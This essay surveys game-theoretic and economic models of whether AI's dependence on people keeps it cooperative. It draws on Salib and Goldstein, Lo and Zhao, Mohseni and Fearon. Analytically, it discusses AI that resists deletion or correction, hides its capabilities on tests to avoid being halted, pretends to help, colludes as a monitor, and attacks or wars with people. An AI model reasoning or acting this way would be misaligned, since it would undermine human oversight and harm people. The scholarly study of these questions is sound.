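The 2026 preface goes further and favours laws that stop data centres from using too much energy and land. In Emerson's terms, such a limit would keep AI's owners dependent on human labour by restricting their main alternative to it. The argument then relies on politics as well as economics, since a government would have to keep the limit in place despite opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, it would have to do this while needing its citizens less.

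Smith assumes throughout that people own the AI and receive its profits. One of his remaining worries is that AI might one day demand to own the equipment it runs on.

### Giving AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose making people safer by allowing capable AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue those who damage it, as companies already can.

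Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, and it may delete the old one whenever it likes. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this and try to prevent it. They describe the result as a game in which each side can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disable the other for good. The game's payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

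| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding off. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. Attacking is better in both cases, and for people as well. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

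Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A law against deleting AI might help a little. People would still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better, so it would get perhaps 1,500 by obeying and they would get 3,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it gets from a war, and people would prefer it to the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone.

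But this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only that much to divide between themselves and an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to keep the bargain, so no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise to give up so much.

Salib and Goldstein rely on small contracts that courts can enforce, rather than a contract not to attack, which would be worthless because the winner of a war could destroy the courts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack.

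The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein think including it would generally just raise the number of trades required, but this is true only if both sides are patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 to a player who values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, so that player would always prefer to attack. Such a player would be rather impatient if trades happened daily, but extraordinarily patient if they happened yearly.

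The peace also depends on neither side knowing when the trade will end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote. If everyone knew that AI would stop needing people in a particular year, an AI would have little to lose by attacking just before then. People could foresee this and would have a reason to attack earlier. The expectation of self-sufficient AI could therefore end the trade before such AI exists.

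Even with endless trade and patient players, war remains possible. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is then 1,000 instead of zero. Salib and Goldstein think giving AI legal rights would help here too, by showing it that people intend to trade.

They also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade discourages violence, but none of the groups studied was about to stop needing other people altogether.

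Property could even help AI to reach that point, since an AI with money could buy robots and power stations. Salib and Goldstein would therefore have the law stop recognising the property and contracts of an AI that used its wealth to become better at harming people. They also think that giving an AI rights to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private would make people less safe. The condition on wealth would be difficult to apply to AI infrastructure, because a fleet of repair robots is an ordinary purchase for anyone who runs a data centre but would also remove one of the owner's reasons to keep trading with people.

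### An AI that needs nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI of moderate power. They exclude AI that could reliably defeat humanity, which contracts would not restrain because it "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking.

Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to be rarer than people fear, partly because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at maintaining its own servers. If it is short of chips, controlling repair robots would use computing time that it could spend on finding primes. It would do better to hire people to look after the servers and pay them in vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, they reach the same conclusion as Smith. The AI would save energy by doing the repairs itself, and it would have a strong reason to seize the world's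 power supply and let people starve.

War is also wasteful. If it would destroy 20% of everything, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. An AI could ignore this destruction only if it could win quickly and with few losses, before people could wreck what it wanted. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni objects that the gains from trading with people still shrink to nothing as AI's dependence on them ends.

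Matthew Barnett, who also favours giving AI more freedom, is less worried about that moment. In a short post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) said that an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his thoughts. Later that year, according to Mohseni, Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

Barnett's argument removes the danger that an AI would force people to work. An AI with plenty of robots has no reason to, just as Domar's landowners had no reason to keep serfs once they could hire free workers cheaply. But the AI might still want the land and energy that people live on. How serious that danger is depends on the AI's goals. If keeping everyone comfortable took 0.1% of the AI's resources, an AI that could fully achieve its goal with the other 99.9% would lose nothing by leaving people alone. But the AI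 that wanted prime numbers would always have a use for the last 0.1%.

Mohseni accepts Barnett's point for an AI with a limited goal and people who want only a comfortable life. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI when they think it has made a mistake. In Mohseni's model, an AI that didn't need people would accept correction only if it cared about them enough.

### Helping people as insurance

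Trade and contracts restrain an AI only if it thinks about its own interests. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao describe a process that would work even if no AI ever thought about people. Their model tests Butler's idea that machines would be kind to people because they need them.

The model groups AI systems into lineages, such as a family of models with the same weights and infrastructure. Because the copies in a lineage share so much, a software fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. This happens with probability p in each cycle of training and use. In a cycle without such a failure, a copy can put everything it earns into making more copies, or give up a fraction c of its earnings to do something useful for people. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour alignment, but "helping" is clearer because they mean what an AI does, whatever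 its goals are.

After a shared failure, people try to restore the copies that helped them. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures their accuracy, and s = 0.5 is no better than chance. Each restored copy adds H copies to the next cycle. The lineage can also make some repairs without people, which add A copies for each existing copy, whether or not it was helpful.

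If a share f of the copies in a lineage help people, and an unhelpful copy makes m copies in a normal cycle, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p × log[A + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)]

The first half is growth after a failure, which helping increases as long as people do better than guessing. The second half is growth in normal cycles, which helping reduces. The model uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. A lineage that grows by 50% in each of twenty cycles and then loses every copy ends up with nothing, however high its average growth was. Like insurance, helping slightly reduces the lineage's growth in most cycles but saves it from ruin in a few.

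The share of helpers that makes a lineage grow fastest is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

with a result below 0 counting as 0 and a result above 1 counting as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses from that value because people restore some unhelpful copies by mistake. The third is what it loses because it can repair itself.

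The best share is 50% if failures happen in 5% of cycles, helping takes 10% of earnings, people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself. It falls to about 45% if people are right only 95% of the time, and to about 24% if the lineage can also do a fifth as much restoration as people can. No AI has to work out the best share, because lineages with a different share grow more slowly and, over many cycles, become a smaller part of the AI population.

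### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

The best share is above zero only while people are accurate enough. The threshold is

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

Solving the same condition for the lineage's ability to restore itself gives a second threshold:

A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the example, people must be right more than 74% of the time even if the lineage can't repair itself at all. If people are right 95% of the time, the lineage stops helping once its own capacity for restoration reaches about 42% of theirs.

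Rarer failures make both thresholds harder to meet. If failures happen in 2% of cycles, people must be right about 86% of the time, and even perfect accuracy is not enough once the lineage can do about 20% as much restoration as people can. Making data centres more reliable would therefore also weaken this reason for AI to help, just as people buy less flood insurance where floods are rare.

Instead of relying on disasters, people could reward helpful AI in normal times too, for instance with extra computing. Helping becomes the best policy for every copy in a lineage if (2s − 1) times the reward is at least as large as the earnings a copy gives up by helping. If accuracy is 95% (s = 0.95) and helping takes up 10% of a copy's normal earnings, a reward of just over 11% of those earnings would be enough. This looks more practical than waiting for failures, but people would still need to know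 which systems deserve the reward.

One of the two ways the lineage can become more independent is by investing in its own repair. In the model, as soon as this restores more than helping does for each unit of growth given up, the fastest-growing lineages stop helping altogether.

The other way requires no new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies after a failure, each copy's chance of rescue falls as the AI population grows. The lineage's own repairs then matter relatively more, even though they are no better than before.

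### Who pays for checking

Finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes time and money. A hospital that audits its AI and buys only from developers with a good record pays for the audit itself. If developers respond by making better systems, hospitals that did no audit benefit too. Economists call a shared benefit like this a public good, and people tend to pay too little for it because they hope others will pay.

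Lo and Zhao model two kinds of people, those who check before they restore an AI and those who restore at random. If both benefit equally from helpful AI, those who check always do worse, because only they bear the burden of checking. In the model they gradually die out, and AI's helpfulness disappears with them. If those who check keep some of the benefit to themselves, checking can survive, but only above a critical mass. When too few people check, AI has no reason to help, so they have no benefit to keep.

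This part of the model is needlessly pessimistic. It treats checking as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over generations, but real societies can decide to pay for a public good within a few years. Governments already use taxes to pay food inspectors, because few shoppers could test their own meat. A tax-funded AI inspectorate would make everyone share the cost, although it would still have to be accurate enough to meet the threshold. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real human responses depend on more complex institutions than their model includes.

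### What total dependence on repairs protects

In the model, AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive the human population to zero. This is the model's most reassuring result, and it supports Butler's view on human survival. It holds even if checking is inaccurate and AI is unhelpful, but it assumes that people's ability to restore AI falls to zero as their numbers do.

People would survive, but perhaps not comfortably. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the human population declines, and the AI population collapses because too few people are left to restore it. The human population then recovers, and AI begins to grow again.

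Lo and Zhao's result also assumes a limit on how much harm AI can do in one human generation. It therefore applies only to slow harm, and not to an AI that kills everyone in a day, which is the case Heninger addresses. Heninger's argument requires an AI that foresees its own ruin and holds back, but Lo and Zhao's result does not require foresight.

Once AI can restore itself well enough to grow without people, chance may determine what happens. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations with identical settings but different sequences of failures. In one, AI suffered five shared failures during the first human generation. These slowed AI down while the human population grew, and with it people's capacity to restore AI. Eventually AI became helpful enough for people to thrive. In the other, AI had only one failure in that time, and people declined towards extinction. People came out ahead within ten generations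 in 52% of 1,000 such runs. Nobody knows the real values of the settings, so this figure is not a forecast.

### When misaligned variants spread

People can also punish AI that takes too much. Mohseni works out how much punishment would be enough in a population where some AI variants leave a share of resources to people and others leave nothing. Each variant spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned variants spread if

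chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people

Suppose that each round, aligned variants leave 25% of their resources to people, while monitors catch a misaligned variant half the time and take 40% of what it has. Misaligned variants then lose 20% on average (0.5 × 0.4), less than the 25% that aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. A misaligned variant that started with one unit of resources for every 999 held by aligned variants would catch up after about 107 rounds. To prevent this, monitors would have to catch more than 62.5% of misaligned variants or take more from those they catch.

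Under this condition, the more an aligned AI variant leaves to people, the greater its disadvantage and the stricter the monitoring needed to protect it from rivals.

Using AI systems as monitors is also a problem because misaligned monitors may not report other misaligned systems. Suppose monitors would catch 80% of offenders if all the monitors were aligned, and offenders lost half their resources. The expected loss would start at 0.4, above 0.25, but would fall as misaligned variants spread among the monitors. Once these variants made up more than 37.5% of the population, they would take over. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch.

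These results assume that the variants that keep the most resources multiply. At present, developers and customers largely decide which models to copy, and Mohseni counts their decisions to drop a model as sanctions. A developer that completely retires a model takes away all of the model's resources, so the chance that someone notices the misconduct matters most.

Harsher punishment may make misconduct harder to notice. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao suppose that people misjudge 10% of AI systems and prevent some of the copying by those that seem unhelpful. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Honest helpers then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If it is weaker, AIs that ignore people grow faster, and if it is stronger, pretenders do, because pretending always reduces growth by 15% while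 an honest helper risks the larger penalty whenever people misjudge it. In the invented example where aligned variants leave people 25%, taking away 80% of a misaligned variant's resources instead of 40% would not help if more variants learned to hide and the chance of detection fell from 50% to 20%.

People also have to keep selecting for helpfulness after they have bred a helpful population of AI. Lo and Zhao consider what would happen if people lifted their restrictions and then restored AI systems at random. If helping shrank a fully helpful lineage by 5% per cycle relative to an unhelpful one, and AI went through 50 cycles in a human generation, the helpful lineage would fall to about 8% of its original relative size within that generation.

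## What dependence guarantees the weaker side

People who are reassured by AI's dependence disagree with those who aren't, first of all, about whether needing someone is reason enough to treat them well. Emerson's equation can't settle this, because it measures how much resistance one party could overcome in another, not how well off either ends up.

Suppose a company supplies all the water in two villages. The first had no clean water until the company came, while the second had a river until the company diverted it. Both now want water equally badly and have nowhere else to get it, so the company has the same power over each. But the first village is better off than if the company had never existed, and the second is probably worse off.

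The second village's no-interaction baseline, how well off it would be if the company did not exist, is life with a river. Its disagreement point is life with neither the river nor the company's water. The villagers have reason to accept any terms better than the disagreement point, even terms that leave them worse off than before the company came.

### Terms that already reflect dependence

R. Harrison Wagner (1988) argued in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* that a trading partner's greater need does not by itself give a country political influence over that partner, because the terms of trade may already reflect the unequal need. He was objecting to a common view in international relations that a country can turn such need into influence.

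Suppose an AI and a repair firm gain a total of 100 a year by working together. The firm needs the contract more than the AI does, so it has settled for 30 and the AI keeps 70. The AI then threatens to end the contract unless the firm stops campaigning for emergency shut-off switches. If the firm were desperate enough to stop without compensation, it would also have worked for less than 30, and the AI would already have bargained it down.

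The AI can still pay the firm to drop the campaign. If dropping it costs the firm 10 and is worth 15 to the AI, an extra payment of 12 makes both better off. If it is worth only 5 to the AI, no payment can benefit both. Which side needs the contract more does not matter in either case.

This argument assumes that both sides have already bargained as hard as they can, but in many dealings with AI they haven't. A chatbot company may charge the same monthly price to someone who would hardly notice losing the service and to someone who consults it before every decision. The second user would accept much worse terms, so the company has power over that user that it doesn't use when it sets the price.

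The objection also applies to people's power over AI. A chip maker that already charges AI companies the most they will pay can't also demand safety rules unless it accepts a lower price. To know how the weaker side fares, we have to look at everything it gets and gives up, not just at who needs whom more.

### A model of the whole bargain

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni treats the whole relationship between people and AI as one bargain. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both species better off than they would be without each other. For people, the baseline for comparison is the world before AI.

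The two sides divide one unit of resources. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | people's share of the resources (AI gets 1 − x) |
| s | how productive resources are in human hands |
| x̄ | the share people need to keep supplying labour and infrastructure |
| x_h | the share that makes people as well off as before AI |
| κ | AI's capability: how much it achieves per unit of resources |
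| θ | AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity it keeps without people |
| α | AI's alignment: the weight it gives to people's payoff |

People's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

which rises with their share, but by less and less. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Now suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands (s = 4). People can then reach 0.63 with a quarter of the resources, so x_h = 0.25. AI could take almost three quarters of everything and still leave people better off than before.

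AI's output, measured by its own goal, is κ(1 − x) if people get at least x̄. If they get less, their work stops and the output falls to κθ(1 − x). At θ = 0 AI produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it produces just as much without them. Cotra's measure of dependence, the fall in output if nobody could work, is 1 − θ in this notation. AI's overall payoff is

(1 − α) × AI's output + α × people's payoff

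An AI with α = 0 therefore gives people resources only to pay for what they supply.

### What an AI that doesn't care would pay

An AI with α = 0 can keep everything and produce κθ alone, or leave people a share x and produce κ(1 − x) with their help. It gains from their help only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ

which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. For people to be better off than before AI, x must be more than x_h. It must also be at least x̄, or they can't do the work. A share that meets all these conditions exists only if

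θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

If x̄ = 0.1 and x_h = 0.25, the limit is 0.75. At θ = 0.6, AI would give at most 40% of the resources for people's help, and people need just over 25%. A share of 30% would give people 0.70 instead of 0.63 and AI 0.7κ instead of 0.6κ. At θ = 0.8, AI would give at most 20%, which is less than people need.

Capability doesn't affect the condition because it multiplies AI's output by the same factor with or without people. In this model, a highly capable AI that still needs people can be a better partner than a less capable one that doesn't. This gives some support to the view that dependence is reassuring, since greater capability alone doesn't end the exchange.

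But the condition shows only that a good deal is possible. The deal the two sides reach also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. People might then lose some of what they had before AI, whether in a fight or because AI outbids them for land and energy. Mohseni calls the fraction they would lose δ. If δ = 0.3, people's disagreement point is 70% of 0.63, or about 0.44.

The other influence on the deal is AI's bargaining power, p, which stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The model uses a standard formula from bargaining theory, in which the agreement maximises

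(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

with each side's gain measured from its disagreement point. With s = 4, x̄ = 0.1, θ = 0.6 and δ = 0.3, the results are:

| AI's bargaining power (p) | People's share | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) | AI's output (0.60κ alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 0.72 | 0.68κ |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.74κ |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.80κ |
| nearly 1 | 15% | 0.44 | 0.85κ |

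In the bottom two rows, AI needs people and pays them, and both sides prefer the deal to no deal. People are still worse off than if AI had never existed.

An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pushes people down to their disagreement point or to the payoff from x̄, whichever is higher. Here the latter is only 0.33. If people had more to lose from a breakdown, so that their disagreement point fell below 0.33, AI would still have to give them a payoff of 0.33 to keep them working. AI's need for their work guarantees people their upkeep, which in this example is worth about half of what they had before AI.

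Oddly, the 0.44 in the last row would be the same at θ = 0, when AI can achieve nothing without people, because the model treats bargaining power as separate from dependence. A party can be totally dependent and still have overwhelming bargaining power, like a king whose farmers can't organise, but there is no reason to expect this in general. With equal bargaining power, people's payoff falls as AI becomes less dependent on them, from 0.83 at θ = 0 to 0.64 at θ = 0.6 and 0.54 at θ = 0.75.

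Mohseni also considers one hypothetical path on which AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm people would suffer from a breakdown all rise together. On that path, a good deal remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their baseline when θ is about 0.34. At that point, AI would still lose two thirds of its output without people. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why people could start to lose out long before AI is self-sufficient.

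Competition among AI systems would help people while it lasted. If several AIs bid for people's help at θ = 0.6, they would raise people's share to as much as 40%, for a payoff of 0.80. At θ = 0.8, the highest bid would be 20%, for a payoff of only 0.55. Copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might also bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what AI can produce, but it doesn't remove the limit, because what they add has to be worth more than the share they need.

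### Costs that people can impose

People may have leverage even over an AI that doesn't need their work, because they might be able to damage what it has. Mohseni measures this by γ, the output AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. A share that AI would accept and that leaves people above their baseline then exists if

max(x̄, x_h) < 1 − θ + γ

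For example, at θ = 0.9 AI's need for people gives them leverage of only 0.1, less than the 0.25 they require. If people could also destroy a fifth of AI's output, their combined leverage would be 0.3, which is enough. At θ = 1, their leverage comes entirely from the threat of damage, so they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of AI's output.

This becomes harder as AI grows more capable, because γ is a fraction of what the AI can produce. Suppose people can destroy 30 units of output. That is 30% of what an AI with κ = 100 can produce, but only 3% if κ = 1,000. To keep the same leverage, people would have to be able to destroy 300 units.

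Leverage of this kind also gives an AI no reason to want people around, as needing them would. An AI that only fears people would be better off if they were gone, so it would have good reason to spend resources on protecting itself or disarming them. Courts and other institutions that punish a powerful AI have the same weakness, since the penalty must remain large compared with what the AI could gain by ignoring it.

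### How aligned an independent AI would have to be

If AI neither needs people nor has anything to fear from them, only its alignment can keep them above their baseline. At θ = 1, leaving people the share x_h costs AI κx_h in output and raises people's payoff from 0 to their baseline, b_H. AI prefers this to keeping everything only if

α × b_H > (1 − α) × κx_h

and rearranging gives the least alignment that could be enough:

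α > κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

With x_h = 0.25 and b_H = 0.63, the minimum is about 0.80 at κ = 10 and 0.98 at κ = 100. A larger share for people would not lower it, because each extra unit of resources benefits them less than the one before. If AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, the minimum rises to about 0.87 at κ = 10 and 0.99 at κ = 100.

The value of α depends on the units used to measure AI's output and people's payoff, so these numbers don't mean that an AI has to be "98% good". Only the direction of change means much. As κ grows, sparing people requires AI to give up more of what it wants, so it has to care more about them to accept the loss.

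The requirement approaches 1 only if AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to its worth to people. Salib and Goldstein's prime-number AI would probably fit this description, while an AI that wanted only to run a single hospital well would not. If AI's goals aren't insatiable, people may still need it to be aligned, but the requirement doesn't keep rising towards 1.

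Growth could also keep the requirement down. If s rose from 4 to 40 while κ rose from 10 to 100, people would need only 2.5% of the resources to match their old standard of living, and the minimum would stay at 0.80. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people will always need some land, food and energy. An AI with an open-ended goal could use those too.

An AI whose goal has a limit would still need some alignment to accept correction from people, and Mohseni calculates how much. Suppose such an AI has nearly all the bargaining power and would fully achieve its goal if nobody interfered. With c for the weight people give to control and ρ for how likely they are to use full control to correct the AI, the requirement is

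α ≥ ρ / (ρ + c)

If c = 0.25, this is 0.5 when people would correct it a quarter of the time and 0.75 when they would correct it three quarters of the time. The more effective the oversight is, the more AI has to care about people to tolerate it.

Training might also produce an AI that cares about a measure of people's welfare, such as their reported satisfaction, rather than the welfare itself. If α = 0.9 but only 30% of the measure responds to how people are doing, the AI bargains like one with α of about 0.73. That is below the minimum of 0.80 at κ = 10, although its developers might think they had succeeded.

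One well-aligned AI among many would not be enough either, at least if AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. When several AIs care about people, each benefits if another provides for people, so only the most caring give, and they then grow more slowly than the rest. In Mohseni's model, people's share eventually falls to x_h or below if even one AI that has its own resources is insufficiently aligned.

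### Why a good deal today may not last

A deal that suits both sides can still fail if one of them is about to become much stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can lead two rational states into a war that both would rather avoid.

Suppose a rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 60% chance from next year on, and that war destroys a fifth of everything the two states have. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 56% of the total (0.7 × 0.8). If it waits, the rising state could expect 48% from a war (0.6 × 0.8), so the declining state will have to offer at least that much and can keep at most 52%. Unless the declining state cares mainly about the coming year, it does better by attacking now.

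Both states would do better with a permanent split of 60% to 40% in the declining state's favour than with a war this year. The declining state would get 60% instead of 56%, and the rising state 40% instead of 24%. But the rising state can't credibly promise to accept 40% forever, because next year it could get 48% by fighting. This commitment problem can arise even when neither side misunderstands the other or is especially greedy.

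The declining state in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it fears an attack. Fearon's examples include the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. He also mentions Germany's fear of Russia's growing army in 1914, though he thinks this fear made war more likely only in combination with other causes.

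Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the same mechanism causes several apparently different kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows too fast for the gains from peace to offset. In the example, peace saves 20% of the total, but the rising state's expected share from a war goes up by 24 percentage points in one year. If its chance of winning had risen only to 50%, the declining state could have kept 60% by waiting and would have had no reason to attack. Slower change is less dangerous because the rising side can compensate the other by taking very little while it is still weak.

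People lose bargaining power as AI becomes less dependent on them. They might not go to war over this, but they could halt the development of more capable AI while they still have the leverage. In Mohseni's model, people halt if the later bargain would leave them worse off than today's. Halting can be wasteful, because both sides might have gained from continuing on fairer terms that AI could not guarantee.

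Partial alignment can make the problem worse. Mohseni works through an example in which AI becomes fifty times more capable between two periods, and its later independence and bargaining power vary across cases. People halt wastefully in 65% of these cases if α = 0, but in 86% if α = 0.8, because a more caring AI treats them better in the first period and so gives them more to lose. The figure falls to 43% at α = 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. An agreement that bound AI to later terms would also help, but people would have to make it while they could still credibly threaten to halt.

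People also need to know when to halt AI, and AI may have reason to conceal this. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests catch 40% of the AIs that hide their abilities, hiding is worthwhile as long as its other drawbacks amount to less than 6. This applies to aligned and misaligned AIs alike if they value continuing, so catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't reveal which kind it was. A rule that halts AI based on capability alone therefore gives every capable AI that values continuing a reason to underperform on the tests.

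### Could it come to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. He expects commitment problems to be unusually severe. More data and computing make AI more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. Each of these could shift the balance of power faster than it has usually shifted between countries.

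Settling some of these disputes would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation with people, and one that got permission to improve itself could become stronger. Countries have the same difficulty in bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, since whoever gets it is in a better position to demand more.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, each would expect to get 56% of the original total by fighting, and no division could give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI's abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. He adds that many people may refuse to believe that AI could be an opponent, and so see no need to bargain.

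Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. Limiting growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, though people would have to enforce the limit against companies and governments that gain from breaking it. Goldstein leaves out AI that is dramatically stronger than people. Bargaining models are of little use for understanding a conflict in which the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, such as one between a person and an anthill.

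*Economic Interdependence*, a study of pairs of countries between 1870 and 1938, found that those with extensive economic ties were more likely to get into militarised disputes, even after allowing for shared borders, alliances and relative strength. It found no detectable effect on wars, but the data contained only 14 wars, so an effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Mutual dependence should leave more room for a deal, because both sides have more to lose from war, but close ties also give countries more to quarrel about, which may partly explain the disputes.

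### Mitochondria and horses

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago. They survive because their hosts still need them. But as Mohseni points out, most of their genes have moved into the host cell's nucleus, giving the host control of them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for.

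People fed, housed and bred working horses for thousands of years because horses were useful. After tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Many of today's horses are alive because people enjoy riding and keeping them. In the model's terms, alignment has partly replaced exchange, but it supports far fewer horses.

These cases fit the claim that being needed protects the weaker partner only while the need lasts. But they were chosen to illustrate an argument, and a survey of many partnerships would be better evidence. Unlike horses, people can also see their replacements coming and, if they act early enough, can refuse to help build them or demand a share in them.

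If people survived but ended up like Butler's farm animals, they might have better food and shelter than at their baseline and still have lost most of what they valued.

### How much weight the model can bear

The condition on θ follows from the model's definitions, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the assumptions behind it, several of which are open to doubt. Mohseni assumes but doesn't show that more capable AI will need people less, bargain harder, be able to do people more harm and have less to fear from them. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, in which case θ would never reach 1.

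The harm people would suffer from a breakdown, δ, is just as important. The bleaker conclusion requires AI to want things that people already have. If AI could pursue its goals without taking anything from people, δ would be zero, and an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave people at their old 0.63, not at 0.44. They would no longer benefit from the relationship, but they would be no worse off than before AI.

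The model also treats people as one party and, in most of its results, AI as another. As long as AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. An average can be misleading here, since a few owners might do extremely well while most people fall below their baseline.

Some readers will also dispute the baseline, because it measures whether AI makes people better off, which is the hopeful view's claim, and not whether they get a reasonable share. If s rose to 100, people would be as well off as before AI with 1% of the resources. An agreement that gave them 2% would count as a success in the model, though many people would consider it unfair.

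Mohseni tested how much the results depend on particular numbers by repeating the calculation for 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides without any alignment was possible in 62% of the combinations, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. AI's bargaining power accounted for the difference. When AI's goals were insatiable, 42% of the combinations required α of at least 0.9, and when the value of its goals didn't grow with capability, none did. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. They do show that the need for near-perfect alignment depends on the assumption about AI's goals, while the limit on exchange doesn't.

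Nobody has measured any of these quantities for real AI systems. Bargaining power and alignment would be very hard to measure even in principle. Independence is more promising, because researchers can examine mines, power stations and chip factories and ask how much of their output would continue without people. Mohseni recommends tracking independence alongside AI's capabilities, since people would be in a much stronger position with a very capable AI whose θ is near zero than with a less capable one that could already maintain itself.

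## How many people AI's infrastructure needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. In a 2026 debate with Lee, she admitted that she didn't know the real number, and he didn't dispute her guess. They disagree by decades about when AI systems will no longer need people to sustain them.

In Mohseni's model, θ is zero whether AI needs fifty million people or fifty, as long as it can't run without them. The number still matters because it shows how far AI is from running without people. It is hard to estimate, partly because an industry's workforce includes many people AI could do without, and partly because the answer depends on how long AI has to keep running. An unstaffed power grid could fail within days, while a chip that already works no longer needs the mine that supplied its quartz.

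### Data centres run on few people

Data centres are among the least labour-intensive buildings in the economy, according to Brookings, an American research institute. Lightcast, which analyses job markets, found that building one takes 1,000 to 10,000 workers, but running it takes 50 to 400. Virginia's legislative auditors, quoted by the hiring company Classet, say a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 workers, half of them contractors. They work in shifts around the clock, so only about a dozen would be there at any time.

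Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people in the United States had permanent data-centre jobs in 2024. The group campaigns against the industry's claims about job creation, so it has an interest in a low number. It scaled the figure up from Virginia, which had about a third of the country's capacity. The estimate works out at roughly 1.5 people per megawatt. At that ratio, a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw about 1,400 megawatts with their servers and cooling, would need about 2,100 people.

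Even if the rest of the world employed four times as many people in data centres as the United States, the worldwide total would be 115,000, or about 1% of ten million. If Cotra's guess is roughly right, almost all the people AI needs work outside data centres.

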